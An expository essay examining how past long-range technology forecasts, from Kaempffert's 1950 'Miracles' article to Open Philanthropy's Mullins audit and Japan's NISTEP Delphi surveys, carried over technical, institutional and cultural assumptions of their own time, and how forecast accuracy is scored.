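# How past long-range technology forecasts carried over the assumptions of their own time

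## What a forecast takes for granted, and how it can be checked

Long-range technology forecasts describe what people will be able to make, and how they will live with it, ten or more years ahead. Governments, companies, research institutes and magazines have published them for well over a century, in forms ranging from tables of dates to stories about an imagined family. Many of the target dates have passed, so researchers can compare the forecasts with events. They have mostly checked whether the predicted inventions arrived, not whether fuels, firms, laws, families and habits stayed the same, as the forecasters assumed. People who now write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to assume that most of the world will stay as they know it, which is one reason to find out what kinds of background assumptions have tended to prove wrong.

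### Claims and assumptions

A *claim* is a statement in a forecast about what will happen, which a reader can later mark right or wrong. A *carried-over assumption* is something true at the time of writing that the forecaster assumes, without argument, will still be true at the time described. Most of these assumptions are harmless. For example, nobody in 1950 needed to argue that people in 2000 would sleep in beds and use money. A carried-over assumption is *parochial* if it is not true at the time described.

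A belief can be an assumption in one text and a claim in another. Gizmodo's *Nirvana draws nearer* reprints a 1959 reply to a Mr. Ferar, who thought the automated home would free the American woman for a career. The respondent argued that it would only free her to spend all her time, instead of half of it, looking after her children. A writer who simply drew a woman at the stove of the future was assuming that women would remain homemakers, which these two had debated.

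Assumptions also differ by subject. A *technical* assumption concerns what people can build, at what cost, by which route and how fast. Air & Space's *Big Things Ahead… But Keep Your Shirt On* describes one example, an artist's skyscraper of the future with a large section set aside for a hay and feed store. The automobile upset that plan within ten years. An *institutional* assumption concerns states, firms, law, property, money, employment and other formal arrangements, including whether a given country will still exist. A *cultural* assumption concerns values, habits, family life, the roles of men and women, or what people want.

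Some assumptions, such as those about the price of housework, are hard to classify. A workable rule is to classify an assumption by what would have had to change for it to fail. If several unrelated changes could each have broken it, it is several assumptions, and each needs to be listed separately. The time and materials needed to clean a room depend on machines and detergents, so an assumption about them is technical. An assumption about whether anyone is paid for the work is institutional. Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1976) points out in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* that rural English families routinely employed servants, and that even very small villages had butchers and bakers who took over some of the housewife's chores. Part of housework therefore once had a money price. Assumptions about whom people expect to do the unpaid remainder, and how clean they want the room, are cultural.

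A machine can shorten one task without reducing the total time spent on housework. *Modern Gadgets*, a newspaper item on the American kitchen of 1948, describes a stove that cooked frozen food in 15 seconds, but predicts that the housewife will soon spend as much time operating gadgets as her grandmother spent on housework.

### The Dobsons and their hose

In February 1950 *Popular Mechanics* printed "Miracles You'll See in the Next Fifty Years" by Waldemar Kaempffert, science editor of *The New York Times*. Amusing Planet's *Miracles You’ll See In The Next Fifty Years* (2010) reprints the full text. Kaempffert describes the Dobsons, a couple who live in Tottenville, an invented suburb of 100,000 people, in the year 2000. When Jane Dobson cleans house, "she simply turns the hose on everything", because the upholstery, rugs, draperies and floors are all synthetic fabric or waterproof plastic.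 The water runs down a drain in the middle of the floor, and a blast of hot air dries the room.

That passage makes two claims: that furnishings will be waterproof, and that people will therefore wash their rooms with a hose. The distinction between a material and its use matters because Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found predictions of technology's effects less accurate than predictions of the technological changes themselves. The passage also carries over the assumption that Jane does the cleaning. Kaempffert credits the furnishings to the progress of synthetic chemistry but gives no reason why Jane should be the one to clean them. *Because everything in her home is waterproof*, a post on the sociology blog The Society Pages, points out that technology was to change daily life completely, "except who does housework". Jane also cooks and shops, while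 Joe Dobson pays for the house.

Plastics and synthetic fibres did spread through the home, so the claim about materials was partly right, but the claim about the hose was wrong. Whether the assumption about Jane held depends on how it is worded. Women still did more housework than men in the United States of 2000, but most married women had paid jobs by then, so it was wrong to assume that a married woman would ordinarily be at home all day. The picture's caption calls Jane "the housewife of 2000", which favours this second reading.

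| In Kaempffert's article | Status | Mark for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Furnishings are synthetic and waterproof | Claim | Partly right |
| People clean rooms with a hose and a floor drain | Claim | Wrong |
| Railways are as necessary as in 1950, chiefly for freight | Claim (of no change) | Largely right |
| A woman does the cleaning | Cultural assumption | Held or failed, depending on wording |
| Automatic factories run on vacuum tubes and punched paper | Technical assumption | Failed |
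| Telegraph companies carry urgent letters | Institutional assumption | Failed, apart from a remnant |
| Families buy their own houses | Institutional assumption | Held |

A claim can also fail because of an assumption that isn't about engineering. Wang (2015) reviewed a collection of old *Popular Mechanics* predictions and concluded that difficult engineering was only part of the problem, because scientists had also overestimated the public's enthusiasm for things like sawdust cookies, and many ideas would probably not get past today's regulators. The prediction about cleaning with a hose looks like another example. Builders could have made a waterproof living room with a drain, but few people seem to have wanted one. If so, the prediction failed because of the cultural assumption that a household will accept any surface that saves work.

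Kaempffert acknowledges at the start of his article that the only obstacles to accurate prophecy are vested interests, tradition, conservatism, labour-union policies and legislation. He then sets these aside and considers only processes "now being hatched in the laboratory", which assumes that the obstacles will not get in the way.

Later readers who judged the article as a whole, without stating their criteria, disagreed about its accuracy. John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future*, asked why a well-informed author was "wrong so much more than he was right". The reader who submitted the article to Slashdot, in *Miracles Of The Next Fifty Years, As Of 1950*, found it surprisingly accurate. Popular Mechanics, which had published the article, credited Kaempffert with "remarkable prescience" in an anniversary editorial, *Inside the future*.

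### How a scored audit works

A *scored audit* is a study that lists past predictions and marks each against what happened, using a stated rule. One of the best documented is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The funder chose 17 documents. Mullins's team dropped one that only cited other people's forecasts and took as many forecasts as it could from the rest, 769 in all. It judged 761 of these specific enough to assess and was able to determine the outcomes of 435. The sample shrank by over two fifths for reasons that had little to do with whether the forecasters were right, mainly a lack of time and reliable records.

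Whether a forecast can be checked also depends on its wording. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions, or billions of users, and each reading puts the event in a different decade. Mullins dealt with vagueness by giving such words fixed meanings. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "most" meant more than half. Mullins treated both "will" and "likely" as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded sentences that used "may" or "could".

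Two of Mullins's other rules concern assumptions. The team excluded causal forecasts, those of the form "because of X, Y will happen", as unverifiable. The rule removed few sentences, so it hardly affects the scores, but those were the sentences in which forecasters gave their reasons. The team also found forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union for dates when neither existed. It recorded these as needing more interpretation and remarked that the forecasters could not have anticipated the change. The team therefore recorded a parochial assumption about institutions, that the Soviet Union would continue to exist, as a difficulty in interpreting the forecast.

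Judges can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when its wording is fixed. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), a test of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, the judges disagreed most over the statement that computation is everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue. On a statement about the brain's specialized regions, more than 46% of them chose "Cannot Decide". In an earlier round, *Assessing Kurzweil*, slightly more than 10% of predictions were judged impossible to decide. Mullins relied on researchers instead of a panel. One researcher looked for at least two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked the result.

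A success rate means little without the time window used to score it. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length either way, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast of *t* years, that window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide. To estimate the success rate of random guessing, Mullins assumed an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years (the longest forecast, 36 years, plus the largest error kept, 23). The chance of a hit is then (1 + 0.6*t*)/59, which averages 21% over forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years. If the window widens to 100% either way, random guessing would succeed 60% of the time. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find even this baseline convincing. It also does not account for how easy a forecast was. Kaempffert's forecast of an "electronic stove", for example, was easy because such stoves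 were on sale two years before the article appeared.

Mullins also excluded twelve forecasts, all of them failures, as extreme outliers with errors of more than 23 years. Two concerned the labour force, and one, filed under "Gender", was a 1978 forecast for 1990 that came true in 2016. Excluding extreme errors may leave the slowest social changes out of an audit, though three cases are too few to support a general conclusion about social forecasts.

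Checking forecasts also requires a rule for partial hits. When a forecaster expected solar cells to reach 40% efficiency and they reached 36%, Mullins called the forecast partially realized. The annual State of AI Report's *Predictions* page publishes two scores, one with half credit for partial hits and one with none. The choice of rule can change which forecasting method ranks first. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found quantitative methods the most accurate, but forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that happened at all.

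### Nothing to divide by

Auditors can count a forecast's claims because they are written down, but most of its assumptions are unstated. The prediction that Jane Dobson would clean her house with a hose depends on beliefs about piped water, private houses, marriage, dirt and how chairs are used. This list could always be extended, so there is no agreed total from which to calculate a failure rate for assumptions.

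A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor finds six parochial assumptions in an old forecast: one technical, one institutional and four cultural. Because two thirds of these failures are cultural, the auditor may conclude that forecasters are worst at culture. Suppose the auditor then lists in detail the assumptions that held, and a colleague merges those that look like duplicates, such as "people eat at tables" and "families eat together".

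| Kind | Failed | Held, detailed list | Failure rate | Held, merged list | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Institutional | 1 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| Cultural | 4 | 36 | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| All | 6 | 41 | 13% | 9 | 40% |

Cultural assumptions fail least often on the detailed list but as often as technical ones on the merged list, even though the forecast and the events are the same for both.

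The list would be longer still if it counted every later invention missing from Tottenville as one of Kaempffert's assumptions. Lienhard points out that nobody in 1950 knew of the integrated circuit. It seems fairer to count an omission only where it shapes the scene. The missing home computer counts because Jane shops by television, while department stores show her bolts of fabric to inspect.

A fixed questionnaire would make it easier to measure how often forecasts' assumptions fail. If an auditor records what every forecast in a sample assumes about who cleans, who pays, which states exist and what fuel people burn, the number of answers provides a denominator, though the resulting rate applies only to those questions. Without a denominator, a collection of failed assumptions can show that a type of failure occurs, and perhaps how it comes about, but not how often.

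Software may not be able to list a forecast's assumptions either. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, extract and score technology predictions from an article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. It gave the same score as human scorers on seven of ten matched predictions. It missed four predictions, including two on birth rates and population policy, which Spicer thinks it probably took to be unrelated to technology. Spicer left open whether the method would work on implicit predictions, and assumptions are even more hidden than those.

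### Hindsight and the failures people remember

Hindsight tends to make failed assumptions overrepresented in the list. A present-day reader notices Jane at once, because family life has changed, but can easily miss the assumptions that still hold, because the reader shares them. Fulfilled claims are also easy to overlook once they seem ordinary. Boing Boing's *Yesterday's amazing house of tomorrow is today's boring house of today* (2011) quotes a breathless 1935 account of a house with an electric refrigerator, a dishwasher and a kitchen exhaust fan.

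Hindsight can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they were. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) put simulated firms, run by AI language models, through fifty years of technological change, and the firms' scores rose as hindsight entered the simulation. The experiment was small, with four runs and two models, but the paper concluded that the scores could not show whether the firms had learned anything. Similarly, a human judge who knows how things turned out may read a vague old sentence as a description of what came later.

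Any check on past forecasts also depends on which ones survive to be read. Joseph Corn and Brian Horrigan's 1984 book *Yesterday's Tomorrows* reprinted the hose picture, *Waterproof Home* reproduces it from there, and io9's *In the Year 2000, You’d Hose Down the House* took its headline from the hose and the dissolving dinner plates. Kaempffert's sober forecast that cancer would not yet be curable would make a less striking headline. *The Art of Forecasting and Futures Planning* (2011), an introduction to the subject in the official American magazine The Next Wave, also opens with famous blunders, including an 1825 dismissal of the idea that locomotives could go twice as fast as a stagecoach. Muehlhauser finds that both sides are selective, with believers in long-range forecasting listing hits and sceptics listing misses.

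A systematic sample of published forecasts corrects for some of this, but it cannot include unpublished ones. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that professional futurists often make forecasts for paying clients, who own them. Those forecasts never enter an audit.

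## Large samples of published predictions

Kaempffert's article can show how a prediction goes wrong, but comparing kinds of prediction takes a much larger sample. Wise checked predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 about future technology and its effects. Mullins checked long-range forecasts that governments, international bodies and research institutes published between 1964 and 2000. Neither set out to study background assumptions, so their results are only indirect evidence about them.

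### American predictions, 1890–1940

*The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a review of research on expert forecasting, puts Wise's sample at 1,556 published predictions, covering social, economic and political changes as well as technological ones. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true when Wise wrote. Including those still coming true can overstate the forecasters' accuracy, since a change that is under way may stop short or arrive decades late.

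Expertise helped little. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Armstrong describes the result slightly differently, saying that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do a little better than outsiders. Armstrong also cites a 1950 study in which 26 experts forecast 123 events in the social and natural sciences, and expertise gave only a small advantage there too.

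Specialists should be good at judging what a device can do, so they should have had a clear lead if most predictions had failed for reasons inside their specialty. Their small lead, or lack of one, suggests that many failures came from outside it, for example from customers, laws or rival inventions. But the result would be the same if nobody could foresee technology decades ahead. Armstrong offers another explanation, that people who feel expert make less use of evidence against their views. In one experiment, practising clinicians saw the relationships they expected in contrived case data, though these were invalid. Reading case data differs greatly from forecasting the next fifty years, but the same habit would help experts hold on to their background beliefs.

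Wise also compared predictions of change with predictions that things would stay the same, and found no significant difference in accuracy. A carried-over assumption is in effect an unstated prediction of no change. Such assumptions are probably correct more often than published predictions of no change, because people tend to predict that something will last when somebody doubts it. But where there is real doubt about whether something will last, Wise's result gives no reason to treat "no change" as the safe answer.

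### Inventions and their effects

The result most relevant to social assumptions is Wise's finding that predictions of inventions were more accurate than predictions of their effects. Somebody has to be able to build a device before it can have any effect, but the predicted effect also requires people to buy the device, use it as the forecaster imagined, and live under laws and customs that allow that effect. A forecaster who is right about the device and wrong about the effect has presumably misjudged one of these other conditions.

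However, there would be a gap even if social assumptions were more reliable than technical ones. Suppose an effect requires both a device and a social condition. Then

*P*(effect) = *P*(device) × *P*(condition, given the device),

which can never be larger than *P*(device). If half the predicted devices arrive, and the social condition holds in 80% of those cases, the effects come true 40% of the time. Predictions of effects do worse than predictions of devices, although the social assumptions held more often than the technical ones. For the social assumptions to be the weaker kind in this example, effects would have to come true less than 25% of the time. (Some effects can also come about without the device, which would narrow the gap.) Wise's abstract reports a significant difference without giving its size, which leaves that comparison open. The gap is therefore good evidence that social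 assumptions sometimes failed, and weak evidence that they failed more often than technical ones.

Predictions about effects may also do badly because they are harder to score. A judge can check "aircraft will cross the Atlantic" against a known date, but has no such test for "aircraft will bring nations together". A strict judge would mark the second prediction wrong, while a lenient one would find something that fits it, so vagueness could raise or lower scores.

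Mullins's team rated how much interpretation each forecast needed, which allows a rough check on whether vagueness explains Wise's gap. Of the forecasts from the NASA report *Outlook for Space*, 79% needed moderate interpretation, yet 68% succeeded, the best result for any document with more than ten verified forecasts. The least successful documents generally had no forecasts that needed a lot of interpretation. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. Vague wording was therefore not associated with failure in these samples, which is weak evidence against vagueness as the explanation, unless Wise judged vague predictions more strictly. A more direct approach is to ask why each forecast failed and classify the answers, as the organisers of Japan's expert surveys have done.

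### Official forecasts, 1964–2000

In 1978 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, forecast the share of women aged 15 to 64 who would have jobs in 1990. Under Mullins's 30% rule, a twelve-year forecast gets 3.6 years of leeway each way, which the team rounded to a window of 1986 to 1994. The OECD expected Canada to reach 55.2%. Canada reached that level in 1985, a year before the window, so the forecast failed. Britain reached its predicted 60.2% in 1987, and that forecast succeeded.

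Among twelve of these forecasts, for countries from Belgium to the United States, only Britain's was a success. Eight of the twelve overestimated how many women would be in work by 1990, and four underestimated it. The OECD's forecasters plainly expected women to move into work rather than stay at home, but in most of these countries they expected the change too soon.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 verified forecasts (35%) succeeded, compared with the 21% that Mullins calculated for random guessing. The team excluded twelve outliers from its statistical tests. Of the remaining 423 forecasts, another 84 came true outside their windows, and 187 had not come true when the team checked.

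Some of the failures are odd because the study treats every forecast as a claim that an event will first occur in about a given year, as Muehlhauser notes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One 1967 forecast was that senility would be reduced before 2000. The team dated the reduction to 1988 and marked the forecast "fully realized", but also scored it a failure because the scoring window began in 1990. Judged on whether it described the world of 2000 correctly, the forecast would have been a success. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study and suggests that others might rescore the collection by different methods.

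### Which subjects did worst

| Subject | Verified forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

These counts add up to 147 successes, five fewer than Mullins's counts by method, so small differences between rows mean little. But the economy's low score differs from the score for demographics by far more than chance would produce (*p* = 0.0001).

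The low success rate of economic forecasts fits the idea that institutional assumptions are fragile, because economic growth depends on policy, trade and finance. Mullins suggests that method may also have played a part, since 53% of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, which generally did poorly. But at the average success rates for the methods used, about 35% of the economic forecasts would have succeeded, nearly twice the actual rate.

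Strict scoring explains a little more of the economy's low score. At least ten of the "economic" forecasts were about the growth of working-age populations in the 1990s, and nine of those failed, some by very little. For example, the OECD expected no growth in Britain, and the actual figure was 0.2% a year. The team marked four of the nine "mostly realized". Counting those four as successes would raise the economy's score to 23%, still the lowest.

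In the other rows, demographic forecasts did at least as well as technological ones, so these rows do not show technical forecasts succeeding and social ones failing. The demographic forecasts had an advantage, however, because most of the adults of 2000 were already alive when the forecasters wrote. A good score for population totals is weak evidence that forecasters understood how those people would live.

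### Trends against experts

| Method | Documents | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 4 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 61 | 16% |

Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each. Quantitative and qualitative trend analysis, which extend past developments forward, both did significantly better than expert opinion. Quantitative trend analysis also beat scenarios, but its lead over models and qualitative trend analysis could have been due to chance.

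Sixty of the 61 expert-opinion forecasts in this sample come from a 1964 Delphi survey, in which the research institute RAND questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. The survey's forecasts included crewed fly-bys of Venus by 1984, and permanent unmanned research stations on Mars and commercial ballistic transport on Earth by 2000. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts come from a United Nations projection of urban and rural population. Part of the gap between the methods therefore comes from comparing forecasts about space travel with forecasts about the size of cities.

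The space forecasts may also have failed for reasons that were not purely technical. American spending on space was still rising in 1964, and a crewed flight past Venus needed governments to keep funding such missions. If the flight never happened because they did not, the assumption carried over from 1964 was about government funding, even though the audit classifies the forecast under technology.

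Mullins concludes that every method was more accurate than uninformed guessing, but the test does not support this for expert opinion. Mullins tested the hypothesis that a method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected it only if the method's record was bad enough. With the outliers removed, experts succeeded ten times in 58, or 17%. That is below the 21% for guessing, but not far enough below to reject the hypothesis, and Mullins treated the failure to reject it as evidence that experts did better than guessing. Trends, models and scenarios clearly beat guessing.

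### Ten years and thirty years

The firm behind the 2018 study had already audited forecasts that covered only technology. Mullins's final paper on that project, which the Office of the US Secretary of Defense sponsored, is dated August 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In a journal article from the project, Fye, Mullins and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate.

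In Mullins's 2018 study, accuracy no longer seemed to depend on time horizon. Success rates were 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. All of these were long-range forecasts, so accuracy may already have fallen by year ten. Longer forecasts were also scored with wider windows, which obscures some of the decline. By Mullins's formula, a random guess succeeds about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Ten-year forecasters therefore did nearly three times as well as chance, while thirty-year forecasters may have done little better than chance.

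In the technology study, experts had been best at predicting whether an event would happen at all. That advantage also disappeared in the 2018 sample, where only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts (67%). The 2018 figure for experts rests on the RAND survey, so it may reflect that survey's subjects more than a general weakness of experts.

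### The forecasts nobody verified

Mullins's team left 43% of the assessable forecasts unverified. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of these had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than most of the differences in success rate between subjects and methods.

The losses were also uneven. For *Agriculture 2000*, a 1983 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, the team's source list gives 38 usable forecasts. The team verified seven and scored them all as successes. One was that family farm corporations and partnerships would become "common", which an analyst accepted partly because family-held corporations owned 4% of farms in 1997. Seven successes of this kind are weak evidence about the accuracy of the other 31 forecasts.

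A forecast can be checked only if someone kept the right records, and record-keeping also changes. Several forecasts gave figures for gross national product, a term that Mullins describes as obsolete since the 1990s. Muehlhauser mentions a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two available sources counted only people aged 15 and over. These forecasters assumed that statisticians would keep measuring the same things.

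The team could most easily check forecasts about things official agencies count, such as people, crops and output. The sample's six subject headings include none for law, politics or family life, and women's jobs appear mostly under demographics. Forecasts about what people would want or how they would treat one another were unlikely to enter the sample, and any that did would have been among the hardest to verify.

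## Japan's expert surveys and the reasons forecasts failed

Japan's government has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971. When its research institute checked the forecasts from the early surveys, it also asked the people judging them why each failed forecast had failed. Their answers are the most direct evidence available from a large sample of which kinds of assumptions proved wrong.

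### Asking the same experts twice

The Japanese surveys use RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. An early model for these surveys was the 1964 survey by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, which forecast crewed fly-bys of Venus.

In Japan's surveys, panels of specialists first list *topics*, each a short description of something that might happen in the next thirty years. A larger group of experts then rates the topics and estimates when each will happen, and the median date becomes the forecast. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). Yokoo works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since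 the fifth. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024) invited researchers to answer the twelfth survey, which had about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055.

Repeating the questions changes the answers only a little. Yokoo and Koshiba (横尾 and 小柴), in *第10回科学技術予測調査「分野別科学技術予測」の詳細分析*, compared the two rounds of the tenth survey. The median date moved in about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed in about half. A second round can correct a hasty guess, but it does little to correct an assumption that all the experts share, because a summary of the group's answers will only confirm it. The experts also had much in common. In the ninth survey, 95% of them were men and about two thirds were 50 or over.

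In the ninth survey, reported in NISTEP's *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査* (2010), the organisers told respondents to assume that the next thirty years would bring no world war and no natural disaster big enough to overturn the economy and society. A year after NISTEP published the report, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, and by May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors. The disaster was smaller than the kind respondents were told to rule out, but it still changed the prospects of nuclear power in Japan.

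The prevention of cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, shows how a topic can move through the rounds. Yokoo gives these dates:

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (1977) | 1993 | 16 |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 4th (1987) | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 5th (1992) | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 9th (2010) | 2023 for a technique, 2032 for general use | 13 and 22 |

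The third, fourth and fifth surveys have two dates because the organisers listed the topic under both medicine and life science. Over 33 years, the forecast date for practical use slipped by 39 years. The experts were right that doctors would still want such a treatment, but they kept assuming that researchers were about fifteen to twenty years away from one.

### What "about 70%" means

For the 2010 audit, the twelve panels that had written the ninth survey's topics reviewed the topics from the first five surveys. They agreed on whether each development had happened fully, partly or not at all by the end of 2009. "Partly" covered topics that had only come about in part, and topics worded so vaguely that a judge could decide either way.

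| Survey | Topics scored | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 615 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 72% |
| 1977 | 645 | 29% | 40% | 31% | 69% |
| 1982 | 779 | 25% | 49% | 26% | 74% |
| 1987 | 1,018 | 17% | 52% | 31% | 69% |
| 1992 | 995 | 10% | 60% | 31% | 69% |

The *realization rate* in the last column hardly changes from survey to survey, but only because partial hits replaced full ones. If partial hits get half credit, the score falls from 53% for the 1971 survey to 39% for the 1992 survey.

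The forecasts in the later surveys had also had less time to come true. But when the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所, 2011), in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, compared the surveys at about twenty years old, the share of topics fully realized still fell from 28% to 10%. The questions had probably become harder, since 24% of the topics in the first survey had forecast dates that the institute classed as short-term, compared with under 2% in the fifth.

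The rating "partly realized" is also inconsistent. Judges in 1994 found that 84% of the 1977 topics had been at least partly realized, while judges in 2009 put the figure at 69%. Inventions rarely disappear, so the two groups probably used different standards.

The 1971 experts forecast a nationwide emergency medical network for 1986, and Yokoo considers that Japan largely built one. The ninth survey nevertheless included a new topic, forecast for 2021, on emergency care that would even out regional differences. Yokoo (横尾, 2010), in *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, the Japanese original of the 2011 article, suggests that the existing system no longer suited a changed society. If so, the experts were right about the network but wrongly assumed, from the conditions of their own time, that it would go on meeting the country's needs.

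The audit did not test timing. A 1971 forecast for 1980 counted as a success even if the development arrived in 2005. In one of its more encouraging results, NISTEP found that in the first three surveys over 80% of topics forecast within 15 years came about, against somewhat more than 30% of those forecast 25 to 30 years ahead. But by 2009 a forecast for 1980 had gained 29 extra years to come true, while a forecast for 2000 had gained nine. That difference could produce much of the gap even if the experts were no better at forecasting near dates than distant ones.

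The auditors also counted topics forecast for 2010 or later if they had already been realized, but left out those that had not. The 1992 survey had 73 topics that were realized early, and excluding them lowers its realization rate only slightly, from 69% to 67%.

The surveys may also have helped their own forecasts come true, which is a more serious difficulty. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) describes the results as reference material for people setting research and development targets. Topics that the experts had rated as important came about more often, which NISTEP attributes to the priority they received.

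If partly realized topics count as successes, the environment, safety, health and life science did well, and transport and energy did badly. The order changes if only fully realized topics count. In the 1992 survey, communications then leads with 34% of its topics realized, and health and medicine drops to 2%. The partial ratings in health could be generous. For example, one topic rated "partly realized" by 2009 was an explanation of how individuals age, applied to anti-ageing therapy.

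A later and more careful audit reached much the same overall figure, with about 70% of topics at least partly realized. The Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022) describes how researchers working for NISTEP checked 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. They looked for press releases and news reports, asked NISTEP's network of experts about unclear cases, and had people with experience of the surveys make the final judgments. The sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that the 2010 judges had marked as failures, which should have lowered the rate slightly. NISTEP published the results in August 2023 as Kurogi and Yokoo's (黒木 and 横尾) *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価*.

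### The reasons the judges gave

In the 2010 audit, the judges gave one or more of five reasons for each failure: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of a rival technology, and little need. The examples below come from Yokoo. The last column gives the kind of assumption each reason usually points to.

| Reason | A forecast that failed | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problem | A vaccine against HIV by 2003 | Technical |
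| Cost | Power stations using a combined coal-gasification cycle by 2005 | Technical |
| Rival technology | Widespread car navigation by optical-fibre gyrocompass by 2004 | Technical |
| Social problem | Organ transplants nearly as common as in Europe and the United States by 2001 | Institutional or cultural |
| Little need | Widespread electronic newspapers, delivered by broadcast, by 2001 | Cultural, sometimes institutional |

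Technical problems were the most common reason forecasts failed overall. Cost was a major reason, and sometimes the main one, for topics on energy, transport, construction, space and the sea. Three of the five reasons concern what people can build, how much it costs or which method they use, so on a simple reading most of the failed assumptions were technical.

Medicine fits that reading best. In all five surveys, the judges cited technical problems for more than 75% of the health and medical topics that failed. Yokoo observes that medicine and life science have clear long-term goals that seldom change. People wanted a cure for cancer as much in 2009 as in 1977, so forecasters could safely assume demand, and the main uncertainty was whether researchers would succeed. Organ transplants were an exception. Surgeons abroad already performed them routinely, but Japan had no law allowing transplants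 from brain-dead donors until 1997, and the judges attributed the failure to a social problem.

The first two surveys had more topics with a social element, and the judges more often cited social problems or little need to explain why forecasts failed. For leisure and forestry topics from 1977, little need was by far the main reason. Technical problems took a larger share in later surveys, as the organisers added more basic science. The mix of reasons therefore depended at least partly on which topics the organisers had chosen, so the high overall share of technical problems doesn't necessarily apply to forecasting in general.

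The organisers widened the questions again for the seventh survey, in 2001. The Institute for Future Engineering's *文部科学省第７回技術予測調査* (2012) lists adding non-technical topics, such as institutions and lifestyles, among that survey's aims. The later audit covered the survey and used the same five reasons for failure, plus "other", but the institute's summary does not give the number of failures for each.

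"Little need" doesn't always mean the experts misjudged what people wanted. Yokoo notes that these topics tended to have low importance ratings from the start, so some of the experts had already doubted them. A judge might also reasonably have attributed the electronic newspaper's failure to a rival technology, because people did come to read news on screens but got it from the web instead of a scrambled broadcast signal.

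### Two failures in detail

The 1992 survey forecast that by 2004 an ISDN network would cover almost every country and that users in Japan would connect to it automatically. ISDN was the telephone companies' standard for carrying speech and data over digital phone lines. The judges attributed the forecast's failure to a rival technology, evidently the internet.

Ten years earlier, the 1982 survey had forecast an international data network for 1994, also covering almost every country and with direct connections from Japan. Yokoo lists that forecast as a success. The two topics described nearly the same service, and the later one failed because it specified how people would get the service. The experts had also assumed that telephone companies would run the world's data network to a common standard of their own. That assumption was about firms as well as equipment, but the judges' label covers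 only the equipment.

A forecast about solar cells failed in a similar way. The 1971 experts expected materials that converted more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the judges counted this as realized. Topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys specified the same efficiency for large cells made of amorphous silicon, and those failed. The ninth survey kept a target of at least 20% for large cells but no longer specified the material.

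The forecast for nuclear waste failed for a different reason. The experts surveyed in 1992 expected Japan to be using a technology for disposing of solidified high-level waste by 2009. The judges gave "social problem" as the reason this did not happen. Japan then had no agreed site for a repository, and a disposal method has little practical use until some community accepts the waste. The ninth survey's respondents allowed for more delay. They expected engineers to demonstrate deep disposal, with designs lasting thousands of years or more, by 2025, but did not expect the technology to be in use in Japan until 2034.

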